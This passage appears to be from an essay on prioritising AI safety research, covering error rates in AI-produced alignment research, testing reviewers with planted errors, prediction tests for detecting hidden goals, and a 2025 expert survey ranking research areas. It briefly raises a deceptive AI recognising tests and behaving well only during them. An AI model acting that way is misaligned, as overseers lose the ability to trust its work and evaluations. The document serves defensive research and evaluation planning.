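AI will soon produce a great deal of research of this kind, and even a small error rate can make conclusions that depend on many findings unreliable. Suppose it produces 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers accept 95 per cent of the correct findings and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the 885 findings they accept, 30 are wrong, or 3.4 per cent. If the errors are independent, a safety assessment that depends on 20 accepted findings has only an even chance of containing no error. If the errors have a common cause, such as a mistaken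 idea that the model applied everywhere, many findings may be wrong together, and the agreement between them is then misleading.

Even when no one can check a piece of research directly, researchers can measure how good the reviewers are. The simplest way is to plant errors in sound research and count how many the reviewers miss. If they miss 30 of 100, their true miss rate for that kind of error is probably between 20 and 40 per cent. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar method on computer code in 2024. People inserted bugs, and a model trained to write criticism caught more of them than paid human reviewers did, though it also reported more nonexistent problems.

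People choose which errors to plant, and an AI may make other kinds. Researchers could also test AI on questions that have since been settled, using models trained only on text from before the answer was known. Such models are expensive to train and will be weaker than the newest ones. A third approach is to require predictions. If an AI claims to have a reliable method for finding hidden goals, researchers could ask it to predict which of fifty models prepared by a separate team contain one. Passing wouldn't prove that the method will work on a more capable model, but a method that fails is not ready for use.

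AI companies have the strongest reason to pay for this work, because they want automated researchers whose results they can use. They probably pay mostly for the parts that also help with ordinary research, where researchers can soon tell whether an idea was good by checking whether it made a model better or a program faster. METR has tried a few tasks that require judgment, and some Alignment Project grants may help, but nobody seems to have a large fund specifically for testing reviewers of alignment research. Of the four candidates, this one looks the most neglected relative to its importance.

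A serious argument against testing reviewers with planted errors leaves out an honest AI that makes mistakes, which is the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe. The argument is that developers may not need elaborate tests of their reviewers if the AI is trustworthy, and that a deceptive AI may recognise the tests and behave well during them. But planted errors also test the human reviewers and their tools, and those reviewers will still be needed if a model turns out to be dishonest.

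This research can start now because the models it needs already exist, whereas debate had to wait for larger language models. Starting early would help, because a collection of planted errors takes many expert hours to build and will be more useful if people have measured several generations of models with it before they have to decide whether to hand over the work. Its makers must keep it secret so that it doesn't end up in training data.

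### How experts ranked the options

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area they knew, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements: that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a "promise" score.

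| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
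| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical work generally ranked higher than theory. The exact order means little, because the top area would have dropped to third place if one of the three people who rated its importance had chosen 4 instead of 5. O'Brien and colleagues say the results are only a rough guide.

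The experts also mostly rated their own subjects, and many were invited because they had written an important paper in one of the areas. Hardly anyone compared a theoretical area with a practical one. So a field whose members are cautious about what $10 million can buy will rank below a field of optimists, even if both would make the same progress.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit puts work with long lead times at a disadvantage. In the simple funding model, if AI starts to speed up research in two years, beginning now helps a six-year project as much as an equally automatable two-year one. But under the survey's second statement, the shorter project gets full credit and the longer one gets almost none, unless it produces something measurable along the way.

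A short horizon is still reasonable for some decisions. A developer who must decide next year whether to release a model can't use a theory that will be ready in 2031, but can use tests of hacking ability now. The survey's first statement also covers solving an area's main problems, so answers to it can identify important work that is slow.

The experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million in two years, and O'Brien and colleagues think these probably need larger, multi-year programmes. Some are in security engineering, including the sealed computing that could help verify an agreement. The others aim at a deep understanding of models, including how to find information that a model has learned but leaves out of its output, which would help anyone who has to judge research the model produces.

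The main recommendations include only the first group. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to start large projects in security and infrastructure in the next two to five years, but their table of actions has no matching entry for understanding models. A funder could correct for this fairly easily by asking the same experts how much later a usable result would arrive if nobody started for another two years.
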